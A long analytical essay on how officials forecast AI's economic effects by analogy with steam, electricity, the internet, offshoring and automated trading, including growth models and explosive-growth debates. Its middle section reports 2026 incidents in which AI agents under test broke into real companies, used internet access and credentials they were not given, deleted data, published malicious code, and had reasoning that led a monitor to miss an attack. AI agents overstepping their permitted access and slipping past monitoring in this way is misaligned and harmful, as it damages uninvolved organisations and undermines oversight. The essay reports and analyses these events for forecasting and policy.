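AI can give TFP a one-time increase. If it raises TFP by 3% over ten years, the low end of the ECB's fast path, growth is 0.3 percentage points a year higher for that decade. Growth then returns to its old rate, but output stays 3% higher than it would have been without AI. The task formula treats AI's effect as this kind of one-time increase.

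AI can also speed up research and so bring a lasting rise in TFP growth. If TFP growth rises from 1% to 1.3% a year and stays there, output is again 3% higher after ten years, but 9% higher after thirty.

A third possibility is that AI is a new input, which firms buy by the unit of computing. An input's contribution to growth is roughly its share of income multiplied by the growth in the amount used. Suppose firms spend 1% of income on AI computing and the amount they use doubles every two years. After ten years they use 32 times as much, which raises output by 3.5%.

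Finally, AI can count as labour. Suppose AI systems now do as much work as 0.15% of the human workforce, and this amount also doubles every two years. After ten years they do about 5% as much work as people, and output is 3.2% higher. After twenty years they do one and a half times as much work as people, and after thirty almost fifty times as much.

| Where the forecaster puts AI | Assumption in the illustration | Extra output after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
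|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time gain in TFP | TFP rises by 3% over ten years | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Faster research | TFP growth is 0.3 points a year higher for good | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Purchased computing | 1% of income, with use doubling every two years | 3.5% | 7% | 11% |
| Added labour | AI's work starts at 0.15% of people's and doubles every two years | 3.2% | 86% | 1,260% |

Over ten years, AI adds about 0.3 points a year in all of these economies, so an official who quotes that figure could expect AI to be either a better tool or a second workforce.

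The last two rows assume the same growth in computing but differ in what computing can replace. The equation for purchased computing fixes its share of spending at 1%, and firms still need people for everything else. In the added-labour row, most of the result depends on the very strong assumption that an AI system can replace any worker outright. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the models that make this assumption and found that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically and cut labour's share of income. Automating research alone would speed up this transformation but might not cause it.

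### What each comparison implies

Steam, electricity and the internet suggest that AI would bring a one-time gain. Each raised output as it spread, and its contribution to growth faded once most firms had it. Offshoring suggests that AI would add labour, since an insurer that hires a contractor in Manila has more workers available. But the supply of foreign workers was limited, so offshoring gives no reason to expect the results in the later rows of the illustration.

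Buying computing is partly like the way factories bought electricity from utilities by the unit. Officials who mention electricity rarely make this comparison. They usually cite the delay while firms reorganised to use it, rather than its price or its share of costs.

None of the usual comparisons is a clear example of faster research producing a lasting rise in growth. Barr came closest when he said that AI might become an "invention in the method of invention", one that makes research more efficient. He put personal computers in the same category, because they had "exponentially expanded our ability to invent things". But the boom in American productivity growth lasted about a decade and ended around 2004, even though researchers kept using computers. Either computers helped research less than Barr thought, or new ideas became harder to find at about the same time.

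Crafts had used nearly the same phrase about the Industrial Revolution. It refers to a change in how people invented things, which his growth figures for steam don't measure, so a forecaster can't take a number from it either.

### When officials step outside their comparisons

Lane went furthest in describing AI as an actor, remarking that it may become an "independent economic agent". In a footnote, he dated the arrival of such systems to the January 2026 release of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and considered that release comparable to ChatGPT's.

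Lane also said that AI was set to change both the level and the growth rate of productive capacity. Yet the scenarios later in his speech use only exposure, adoption and cost savings. They have no term for autonomous agents or faster research, and they give the familiar 0.2 to 0.4 points a year. Lane said that the long-run debate would take decades to settle and that he would concentrate on the shorter run. This is reasonable if research speeds up slowly, but it means that his most striking claims about AI have no effect on his estimates.

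The ECB's estimates of the natural rate of interest had also barely moved, although by Lane's reasoning faster innovation would raise that rate permanently. The bottom of the staff's range had stayed at 1.75% since 2024, and the top had risen from 2.25% to 2.5%. Lane attributed that rise to higher long-term market rates, which partly reflected expected government spending and the ECB's smaller role in the bond market. In December, Vujčić was still quoting the same productivity gains.

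Barr did much the same at the Fed. He thought AI could bring "even greater economic benefits" in research, though they might take time to arrive. But the range he cited for TFP growth comes from adding up gains on individual tasks. He gave no figure for research, or for his scenario in which AI agents replace professional workers.

Warsh's phrase, "potentially a new factor of production", fits purchased computing best. AI companies charge for use by the token, a short piece of text. Warsh reported that the two leading companies were selling tokens at an annual rate of more than $100 billion, more than six times the rate a year before. That is about a third of 1% of American output, though some of the customers are abroad.

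An input that small can't add much to growth yet, unless firms gain far more from it than they pay. Its future share of spending depends on both its price and how much of it firms use. Warsh asked whether firms would pay increasing sums for the best models while the price of older ones fell to the cost of running them. If prices fall as fast as use grows, AI's share of spending will stay small, as in the illustration. He also asked whether tokens would compete with labour, which is the difference between the last two rows of the table.

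Europe largely imports the computing it buys. Lane noted that euro area residents' payments to owners of intellectual property in the United States had grown fivefold in a decade. A euro area firm that produces more with American AI has to send part of the extra income abroad, which a forecast of output alone would not show.

The Fed's growth projections changed in 2026, but not after Warsh's speech. The median estimate of longer-run growth among members of its rate-setting committee rose from 1.8% to 2.0% in March, according to Newsquawk's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections*. Yardeni Research's *FOMC SEP Monitor* shows that it was still 2.0% in June. The Fed publishes these medians without giving reasons for them. The American labour force had barely grown over the previous year, so members probably expected faster productivity growth, but AI is only one possible cause.

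The increase also came before Warsh took office, and he submitted no projections in June, according to FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026). His remark about a new factor of production therefore has no corresponding official number.

### Models in which AI does research

When AI does research, better AI can help produce still better AI. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. For example, if AI does all of a company's software research and the company's AI software doubles in quality in 12 months, the company then has twice the research capacity.

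If each doubling of cumulative research effort brings only half a doubling of quality, the next doubling of quality takes 24 months and the one after that 48. If each doubling of effort brings one and a half doublings of quality, the next takes 9.5 months and the one after that 7.6. The intervals then shrink so fast that, on paper, infinitely many doublings fit into five years. Economists call the point where growth becomes infinite a singularity. Nothing real can grow without limit, so the model must stop being a usable guide by then.

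Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled this loop across several fields of research and added an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years.

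Their result is compatible with Trammell and Korinek's doubt that automated research would be enough by itself, since the result also depends on some automation elsewhere. But the 5% threshold is low, and the harder condition is that AI must do all of the software research. If companies met that condition in the next few years, the explosion would fall within the ten-year horizon of the ECB's scenarios.

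One objection is that a company can't speed up research indefinitely by adding researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, which Epoch AI considers implausible when AI could multiply their number enormously. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce an explosion, though probably a later one.

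### The weak-link reply

The main reply from growth economists is that tasks which are hard to automate hold back everything else. A builder with infinitely fast design software still has to wait for the concrete to set. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put this into a growth model. Their model depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra output of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Economists write it as σ. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changed, then

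> new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti then supposed that AI could do all thinking work, which they put at a third of GDP. Output would rise by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, and by half with σ at 0.5. With σ at 0.75, it would more than triple. A forecaster who thinks firms can easily substitute other tasks for those that hold back output will therefore predict a much larger gain from the same AI.

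This calculation leaves out faster research, so Jones and Tonetti also built a version in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. They ran it on two historical precedents. One assumes that AI continues the automation of American private business since 1950, in which machines improved 3.6 points a year faster than people. The other assumes that the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points.

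| | AI continues past automation | Every industry improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | More than 6% a year by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Effect on income | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

The choice of precedent determines the result here too, even in a model far more elaborate than any official one. The computer precedent has also matched the whole economy poorly so far. Under it, the economy grows by 4.2% a year from 2020, when the simulation begins, whereas the Fed's median projection in June was for GDP to grow by 2.2% in 2026. An economy-wide break in growth could still come later, but it has not happened on the simulation's timetable.

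The result for private business looks safer than it is. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate test of whether growth eventually explodes:

> strength of the loop ≈ (growth in workers' productivity at each task + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ output growth

The automation rate is how fast the share of tasks that people do is shrinking. For private business, the inputs are 0.5%, 1.7% and 3%, which give a strength of about 0.98. Growth explodes when the strength is above 1, and an automation rate of 1.75% would be enough to reach 1.

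The rate comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, which the two economists call a "heroic measurement". When they halve the rate, the gap between machines and people in private business can fall to almost nothing. History therefore can't settle whether growth would eventually explode. It better supports the claim that any acceleration would be slow, because a loop with a strength close to 1 takes many decades to build up.

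Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to these weak links. The models also differ in how they represent research. Jones and Tonetti model the automation of research and of goods production as a single process, so AI research can't be automated much faster than building or nursing. Davidson and colleagues let software research become fully automatic while other work hardly changes. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, and Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode once the last weak links are gone. The dispute is therefore mostly about when growth could explode, which depends on how soon AI can do nearly all of the research.

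Charles Jones helps lead the Fed's task force, so the weak-link argument may well influence the Fed's thinking. The task formula behind the official numbers includes a similar limit, but it leaves out the loop between automation and research that makes growth accelerate in Jones's model.

### How much research AI does

Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, proposes measuring the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

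Automating even a sizeable share of research speeds it up only modestly if people have to do the rest at their old pace. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly, a project would take 75% as long, making it 1.33 times as fast. If AI did 90%, the project would be ten times as fast, and at 99% it would be a hundred times as fast. The weak-link argument is therefore strong while people still do much of the research, but it weakens quickly as AI's share approaches 100%.

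Most firms are some way from the full automation that Davidson and colleagues assume. Lane reported that euro area firms use AI mainly to improve business processes and less to support research. Barr said AI was already yielding discoveries in areas such as drug development and materials science, but he didn't estimate how much of the work it did. Both spoke in early 2026, and neither measured how far AI companies had automated their own software research, which the Davidson model depends on.

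People inside AI companies take the possibility of a rapid acceleration seriously. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published in September.

For a forecast made in December 2026, a one-time gain is still a defensible central case for most of the economy, though it would not be if AI took over most research. An official forecaster could keep the central number and publish a second one that treats AI as added labour, along with the share of work AI does unsupervised and how fast that share is growing. Readers could tell sooner from those two figures than from output which row of the first table the economy is following.

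Slow growth from AI would not mean that its risks arrive slowly. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits, because nearly all of them must be fixed before growth takes off, but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. His example is someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system. That could happen while AI was adding only 0.3 percentage points to annual growth.

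## Which comparisons mislead about autonomous systems

In Jones's example of an AI that hacks the financial system, a person wants the system hacked. But between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. A forecaster who compares AI with an electric motor would not expect this, because a motor has no agency.

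Controllability is too broad a term for comparing technologies. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI loss of control*, observe that even writers who discuss loss of control at length usually don't first establish what control is. Four narrower tests cover most of what matters to a forecaster:

- Stopping: can people notice trouble and halt the technology before it does serious harm?
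- Specification: does it do what its owner asked for, in the way the owner meant?
- Containment: does the harm stay close to the technology and its owner?
- Responsibility: can a victim find out quickly which person or company has to answer for the harm?

### How the older technologies do on these tests

People could stop a steam engine by putting out its fire, and a working engine did nothing except turn a shaft. The danger came from the boiler, which could burst without warning. In the 1830s the US government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852, under which federal inspectors tested steamboat boilers and licensed the engineers who ran them. But in 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. Massachusetts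 wrote detailed rules for factory boilers only after a 1905 explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people.

The harm was severe but local, and the victims' families knew who owned the boat or factory. Under the 1838 law, courts treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless the owner could show otherwise.

Inspectors could also test a boiler by filling it with cold water and pumping the pressure above its working level. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaked or cracked instead of exploding, which made testing a boiler much safer than using it. The boiler also responded to pressure in the same way whether or not an inspector was there.

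Electricity is easier to stop, since a switch turns off a motor and a fuse cuts the current automatically. Because insurers had to pay for fires caused by bad wiring, they backed a testing laboratory from 1894. The United States had a national wiring code by 1897, only fifteen years after Edison opened his New York power station. Failures became harder to contain once utilities connected their networks. In November 1965 a single protective device in Ontario disconnected one power line, the lines beside it overloaded in turn, and about 30 million people lost power. Officials who compare AI with electricity nearly always mean the factory motor, though the grid is the better guide to how failures spread.

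On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and lost control of it. He wanted to measure the size of the network, but because of a bug the worm overwhelmed the machines it reached. It infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), Morris briefly considered releasing a second worm to neutralise the first. System administrators who happened to know each other's phone numbers improvised a defence overnight.

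The worm failed the tests of stopping, specification and containment within a few hours. Investigators identified Morris within days, and a court convicted him in 1990. Five weeks after the worm, the United States announced a national emergency response team with four part-time staff, but the wider network of such teams took until about 2005 to build. Officials cite the internet as an example of rapid adoption but seldom mention this part of its history.

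Offshore contractors have their own aims. They may cut corners or pass the job to somebody cheaper, so firms write contracts, send inspectors and hold back payment. These methods work unevenly. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, some Western brands could not immediately say whether its factories had been making their clothes. But a contractor can lose money, be taken to court or go to prison, which gives it a reason to behave even when nobody is watching.

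### What happened in 2026

The largest incident began inside OpenAI, where researchers were testing AI agents on hacking tasks. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform more than 18 million developers use. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan describe the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to the test.

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a timeline of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. On 26 May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission and didn't shut it down. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff advised that the test could continue. In early July another alert showed that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the test on 7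 July. About 700 agents took part in the attack between 10 and 13 July. OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July but found the last one still running on 29 July.

OpenAI decided to shut the models down 58 days into the sequence and finished doing so on day 64. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no evidence suggests the agents were beyond control, and judging by these dates, they are right. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

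Even so, the episode looks little like switching off a motor, since people can hardly claim credit for the halt. Most of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and nobody knows why, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

Anthropic had more trouble noticing its incidents. The company reported three on 30 July, then found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. It also tested new monitoring software on the records of three of the incidents. The software would have missed the worst one, because the model's written reasoning led the software to treat the target as only a simulation.

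The specification failures had more to do with the models' methods than their goals. In each of Anthropic's incidents, a single copy of a Claude model was attempting the exercise testers had set, and Anthropic found no other goals and no attempt to hide. The models were told they had no internet access, but because of a configuration error they did. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious program in a public software library. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and called this misalignment, meaning that the models acted against their developer's intentions.

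Anthropic then recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. That improvement matters, but an electrical inspector would not approve a fuse that failed three times in ten. Anthropic also warns that the simulated results may not carry over to the real world.

Comparisons with electricity and steam mislead about how containment can fail, because AI agents can share what they learn and motors can't. Fifteen outside systems installed a program that Mythos 5 published, and the model used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's database. At OpenAI, about 1,200 agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files, including discoveries and passwords. Agents in a separate test, which had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face, later found keys that the others had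 left behind and used them to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* gives this ability to share knowledge as the reason for worry.

Responsibility for these incidents is mixed. Hugging Face reported the attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI confirmed its models' involvement on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the breach public. An outside supplier was involved in three of the four companies' cases. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models broke into three companies during a test run by the security firm Irregular. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Meta's model got internet access through its testing partner's error. Anthropic's incidents all happened in tests built by one partner.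 These arrangements are more like those between garment brands and their subcontractors than like a steamboat with its owner's name on the side.

Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to start with the companies' decisions. They argue that words such as "rogue" and "autonomous" help companies present management failures as unforeseeable. Official forecasters should take this seriously, because comparing AI to foreign workers has the same drawback. Someone who calls AI a competing workforce may start to treat its actions as its own rather than the companies'.

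The damage so far is small compared with the damage from steam, and nobody died in any of these incidents. The models were also running without their usual safeguards in exercises that told them to hack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Its wider search of 481 million records of model activity found no other case as serious. But not every incident depended on a misconfigured test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access. Schneier and Raghavan describe an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task at a company in April and deleted the company's database and all its backups.

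### The case that AI is an ordinary technology

The best-known defence of comparing AI with electricity and the internet is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will take decades. They count electricity as normal too, so the word doesn't mean minor. Economists were already interested in the claim that the effects will take decades, and Narayanan has presented the argument in slides published by the World Bank.

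Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies don't hand important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable with less important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They conclude that a machine that misreads commands never gets near the power it would need to cause a catastrophe.

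They add that there are many forms of control between approving every action and trusting the machine entirely. Companies can audit a system before using it, monitor it, give it access only to what it needs, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a limit. A system without such controls would make too many mistakes to be worth buying. Where companies can push the cost of accidents onto other people, as steamboat owners did, regulators can make them pay. They cite self-driving cars as a case where this worked. Waymo, the most cautious of four developers, came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and closed.

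On this view, a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its true probability is zero and that research might settle the question.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents did roughly what the imaginary robot in the paperclip argument did, and OpenAI shut them down. But they misbehaved during the test that the argument relies on to catch them, and the test was connected to the real world. Inspectors could find weak boilers safely, but companies that test an AI agent's ability to hack have to remove its safeguards first, so the test can be more dangerous than normal use. Anthropic also found that its models' behaviour depended partly on whether the evidence pointed to a simulation, a problem boiler inspectors did not have.

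The argument from slow adoption also overlooks harm to people and organisations that never adopted the system. Hospitals and banks take years to trust a new system with important work, and this protects their patients and customers. Such caution did not protect Hugging Face, which had not chosen to use the agents that attacked it. Kapoor and Narayanan had made nearly the same point about criminals in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They wrote that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. The same is true of an agent that attacks by mistake. Adoption curves, on which the ECB's scenarios depend, are therefore a much better guide to who benefits from AI than to who could be harmed by it.

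That May essay answered the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson accepted the comparison with older technologies for jobs and growth but rejected it for risk, because AI can develop dangerous abilities that its developers don't expect. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that people had dealt with internet worms without restricting computers. Instead, software companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their products automatically and released fixes faster. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that the transition was rough, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops and search engines.

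In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. Earlier in the year, they had already acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks almost autonomously for very long periods.

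They still think most of the framework holds. In their view, known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and extra money would do more good in control than in alignment, the work of making models' goals match what their developers intend. They note that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. If that pattern continues, society will get warnings before disasters, as it did with boilers.

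Forecasters most need evidence on this last claim, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because people can only count the incidents they have found. Anthropic's January case went unnoticed for about seven months even though the model did not try to conceal it. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves report that many AI safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly. If agents do, late discovery would become more common. The monitoring software's acceptance of Mythos 5's reasoning is a small piece of evidence for the researchers' view.

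The claim about known methods is sound, but a forecaster has to predict whether companies will use those methods under competition. Steamboat owners could have bought stronger boilers and run them at lower pressure long before 1852. OpenAI resumed a test two days after an alert about its own systems.

### Closer comparisons

Several writers have looked for a better precedent than the motor or the railway. In *Fragments* (2026), the software engineer Martin Fowler likened the incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory. This captures the danger of the testing itself. But a virus has no task, so the comparison leaves out the problem of specifying one. It also implies that the danger ends once the laboratory is secure, but the database that an agent deleted in April belonged to a company doing ordinary business.

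The worm of 1988 has attracted more attention. The Foundation for American Innovation sees 2026 as another "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 term for failures that are bound to happen in complex, closely connected systems. Perrow took such accidents as a reason to redesign or abandon some technologies. The Foundation is more hopeful. It argues that an accident that does little damage shows people where they are weak and gets them to prepare, but warns that the United States will have less time to prepare than it did after 1988.

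*AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) explains where the Morris worm falls short as a precedent. The worm could exploit only the weaknesses Morris had programmed it to target, so once administrators had taken it apart, they knew everything it could do. A model can draw on a vast amount of published knowledge about networks and choose its next step, so administrators who block one route learn only about that route.

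Automated trading, which central banks know well, may be the best precedent available. On 6 May 2010 a large American fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report by the two US market regulators, the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed trading firms then began passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers. If volume had doubled from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000, the program would have sold 18,000 instead of 9,000, in a market that was already falling.

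The Dow Jones share index, which was already down for the day, dropped about 600 points more in five minutes and regained most of that in the next twenty. The crash fits the four tests closely. The program followed its instructions exactly, but they were wrong for the conditions. The damage spread from futures into individual shares, some of which briefly traded for a penny. Regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader with contributing to the fall.

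Pausing trading, though, had a good outcome. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to steady. Regulators later extended such circuit breakers to individual shares. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this in their original essay as an example of how governments can respond to a new danger.

An exchange can halt trading because every trade passes through it. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic could similarly, in principle, halt every copy of a model at once if the model runs on the company's own computers. Nobody can do that with a freely available model that thousands of firms have downloaded. Trading programs also act only in markets, whereas an AI agent with a computer can attempt anything a person could do through one. The flash crash therefore suggests that a well-placed halt can be effective, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone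 will be able to order one.

Comparisons can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making software seem like a society. In August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described OpenAI's agents as a series of "secret AI civilizations". In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus endorses a complaint by Anil Seth, who studies consciousness. Seth accepted that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies need much better testing, but he objected to Patel's language. A forecaster who pictures a civilisation may look for motives and revolts, although the records show software pursuing a poorly contained task.

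### Whether official forecasts include this risk

The growth forecasts leave it out. No term in the task formula can represent an accident, and neither Barr's scenarios nor Warsh's include one.

Some of the same institutions do discuss the danger in their work on financial stability. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, clearly described a failure of specification in which trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, focused its November 2024 report on dependence on a few suppliers, firms making the same trades, cyberattacks and poorly understood models. The IMF's global stability report of October 2024 recommended that exchanges review their circuit breakers in case AI makes prices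 move faster. These discussions all place the danger in markets, and none of them feeds into the institution's growth projections.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February it judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. The summer's incidents did not meet that definition, because the companies regained control, but they were evidence about those abilities. An official who relied on the report in February would have been right about catastrophe but would not have expected the break-ins.

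AI companies may be no better prepared than finance ministries. In 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, which published *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, ran two exercises in which participants responded to an imagined loss of control at a leading AI company. The exercises showed monitoring and response lagging well behind what the models could do.

Economists can reasonably leave accidents out of a central forecast. If an AI accident that costs 2% of a year's GDP has a one in ten chance of happening over a decade, its expected cost is 0.02% of GDP a year, which is small beside a gain of 0.3 points. Nobody has good grounds for the one in ten either, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue about AI risk in general. But a scenario doesn't need a probability. The OBR published one in 2022 for a cyberattack on Britain's critical infrastructure, so at least one fiscal council already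 has a method it could adapt.

The larger effect on growth might come from the reaction to an accident. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that fear of accidents near people's homes caused a powerful backlash against nuclear power in many countries and badly limited its use. If a serious accident made firms and regulators hold agents back, growth could follow something like the ECB's slow path instead of its fast one, and the ten-year gain would fall by about half. A smaller version of this has already happened. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some work on its models and delayed a release while it reviewed its safety practices. The officials' lists of precedents omit nuclear power, a technology that worked and that people expected to spread everywhere before accidents held it back.

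### Which comparison misleads most

The table ranks the comparisons from most to least misleading about autonomous systems. The order would be different for a question about productivity.

| Comparison | Speed it assumes | Agency it assumes | Control it assumes | Main mistake about AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | About four decades, while firms rebuild | None | A switch stops it, and standards prevent fires | Leaves out any harm that the owner didn't cause directly |
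| Personal computer and the 1990s boom | Ten to twenty years | None, since programs follow instructions | Owners control their machines, and only investors are at risk | Treats instructions as a full description of behaviour |
| Steam | About eight decades | None | Dangerous until inspectors can test boilers | Assumes that tests are safe and harm is local |
| Internet | About a decade | None, apart from worms that copy themselves | Slow improvement after each attack | Assumes that experts can take an attack apart and know its limits |
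| Offshoring | Several years, limited by the supply of workers | Full | Contracts, supervision and courts | Assumes that whoever does the work has something to lose |
| Automated trading | Fractions of a second, in a few markets | Narrow | The exchange can halt everything | Assumes that one body can see and stop all activity |

The electricity analogy comes first partly because nearly every institution uses it. The errors it causes also reinforce each other. Forecasters who expect a forty-year wait will think there is plenty of time to write safety rules, and those who picture a motor will think the rules are easy to write. Both beliefs were reasonable about factory electricity, where a wiring code arrived long before most factories had reorganised. But AI agents had broken into companies several times within four years of ChatGPT's release, while most firms were barely using AI.

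The computer is the next most misleading comparison because it resembles AI so closely. AI runs on computers, so an official can easily assume that people control it as they control a spreadsheet, which does only what its formulas specify. Steam would rank higher if speed were the only criterion, since its delay was the longest, but its history at least includes boiler explosions that killed people for decades before boiler makers understood the cause. An official who quoted steam's growth figures together with its boiler explosions would give a fairer warning than one who quoted electricity or the dot-com boom.

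Of the officials' comparisons, only the internet lets forecasters learn that harm crosses borders overnight and that institutions take years to catch up. Offshoring is the only one that includes agency, so it raises the right questions about supervision and about what the owner failed to specify. This makes it less misleading than the internet, though few officials use it. It would still mislead badly about liability, because a firm cannot rely on contracts and courts to discipline an AI agent when only the firm itself, or the company that built the model, can be made to pay.

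## How well forecasting by analogy works

Researchers have tested forecasting by analogy on strikes, takeover bids, gadget sales and government subsidies. Officials use it to forecast how much a new technology will add to growth over a decade, but nobody appears to have tested it on that question. Alghassab, Nikolopoulos and colleagues (2019) came closest in *Long-Term Economic Forecasting with Structured Analogies and Interaction Groups*, which applied the method to the economy, but they did not set out to measure the method's accuracy.

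### Experiments with experts

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, gave experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, mostly disguised, and asked them to pick the outcome from a list of three to six. The conflicts included a hostile takeover bid for a telephone company and a country's threat to bomb its neighbour's new dam.

Some experts used only their judgement. Others listed as many similar past cases as they could, scored each for similarity from 0 to 10, and matched each outcome to one of the options. The researchers then used the outcome of each expert's highest-scoring case as the forecast. These forecasts were 46% accurate, compared with 32% for judgement alone, and experts who recalled several cases did better than those who recalled one.

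| How the forecast was made | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, one case recalled | 38% |
| Structured analogies, two or more cases recalled | 56% |
| Two or more cases, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The researchers did not assign the number of cases each expert used. Experts who could think of several may have known more, so the gap between 38% and 56% probably overstates what a forecaster would gain by adding a case. The 60% comes from only 23 forecasts. The method also did much worse than guessing on the telephone takeover, where 8% of the structured forecasts were right, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

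Experts often predicted worse when they overruled good analogies. In 22 cases, an expert's prediction contradicted the outcomes of the analogies that expert had listed. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, whereas the researchers' rule would have been right 45% of the time. Officials make the same kind of adjustment when they cite electricity's long delay and then say AI will be quicker. The adjustment is sensible if they can name what has changed, as they can with power lines and old mills, but the experiment gives reason to distrust adjustments based on a general impression.

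Confidence and experience were poor guides to accuracy. Experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse with structured analogies than those with less. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that in a related study of unaided judgement, experts' high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and their low-confidence forecasts 41%.

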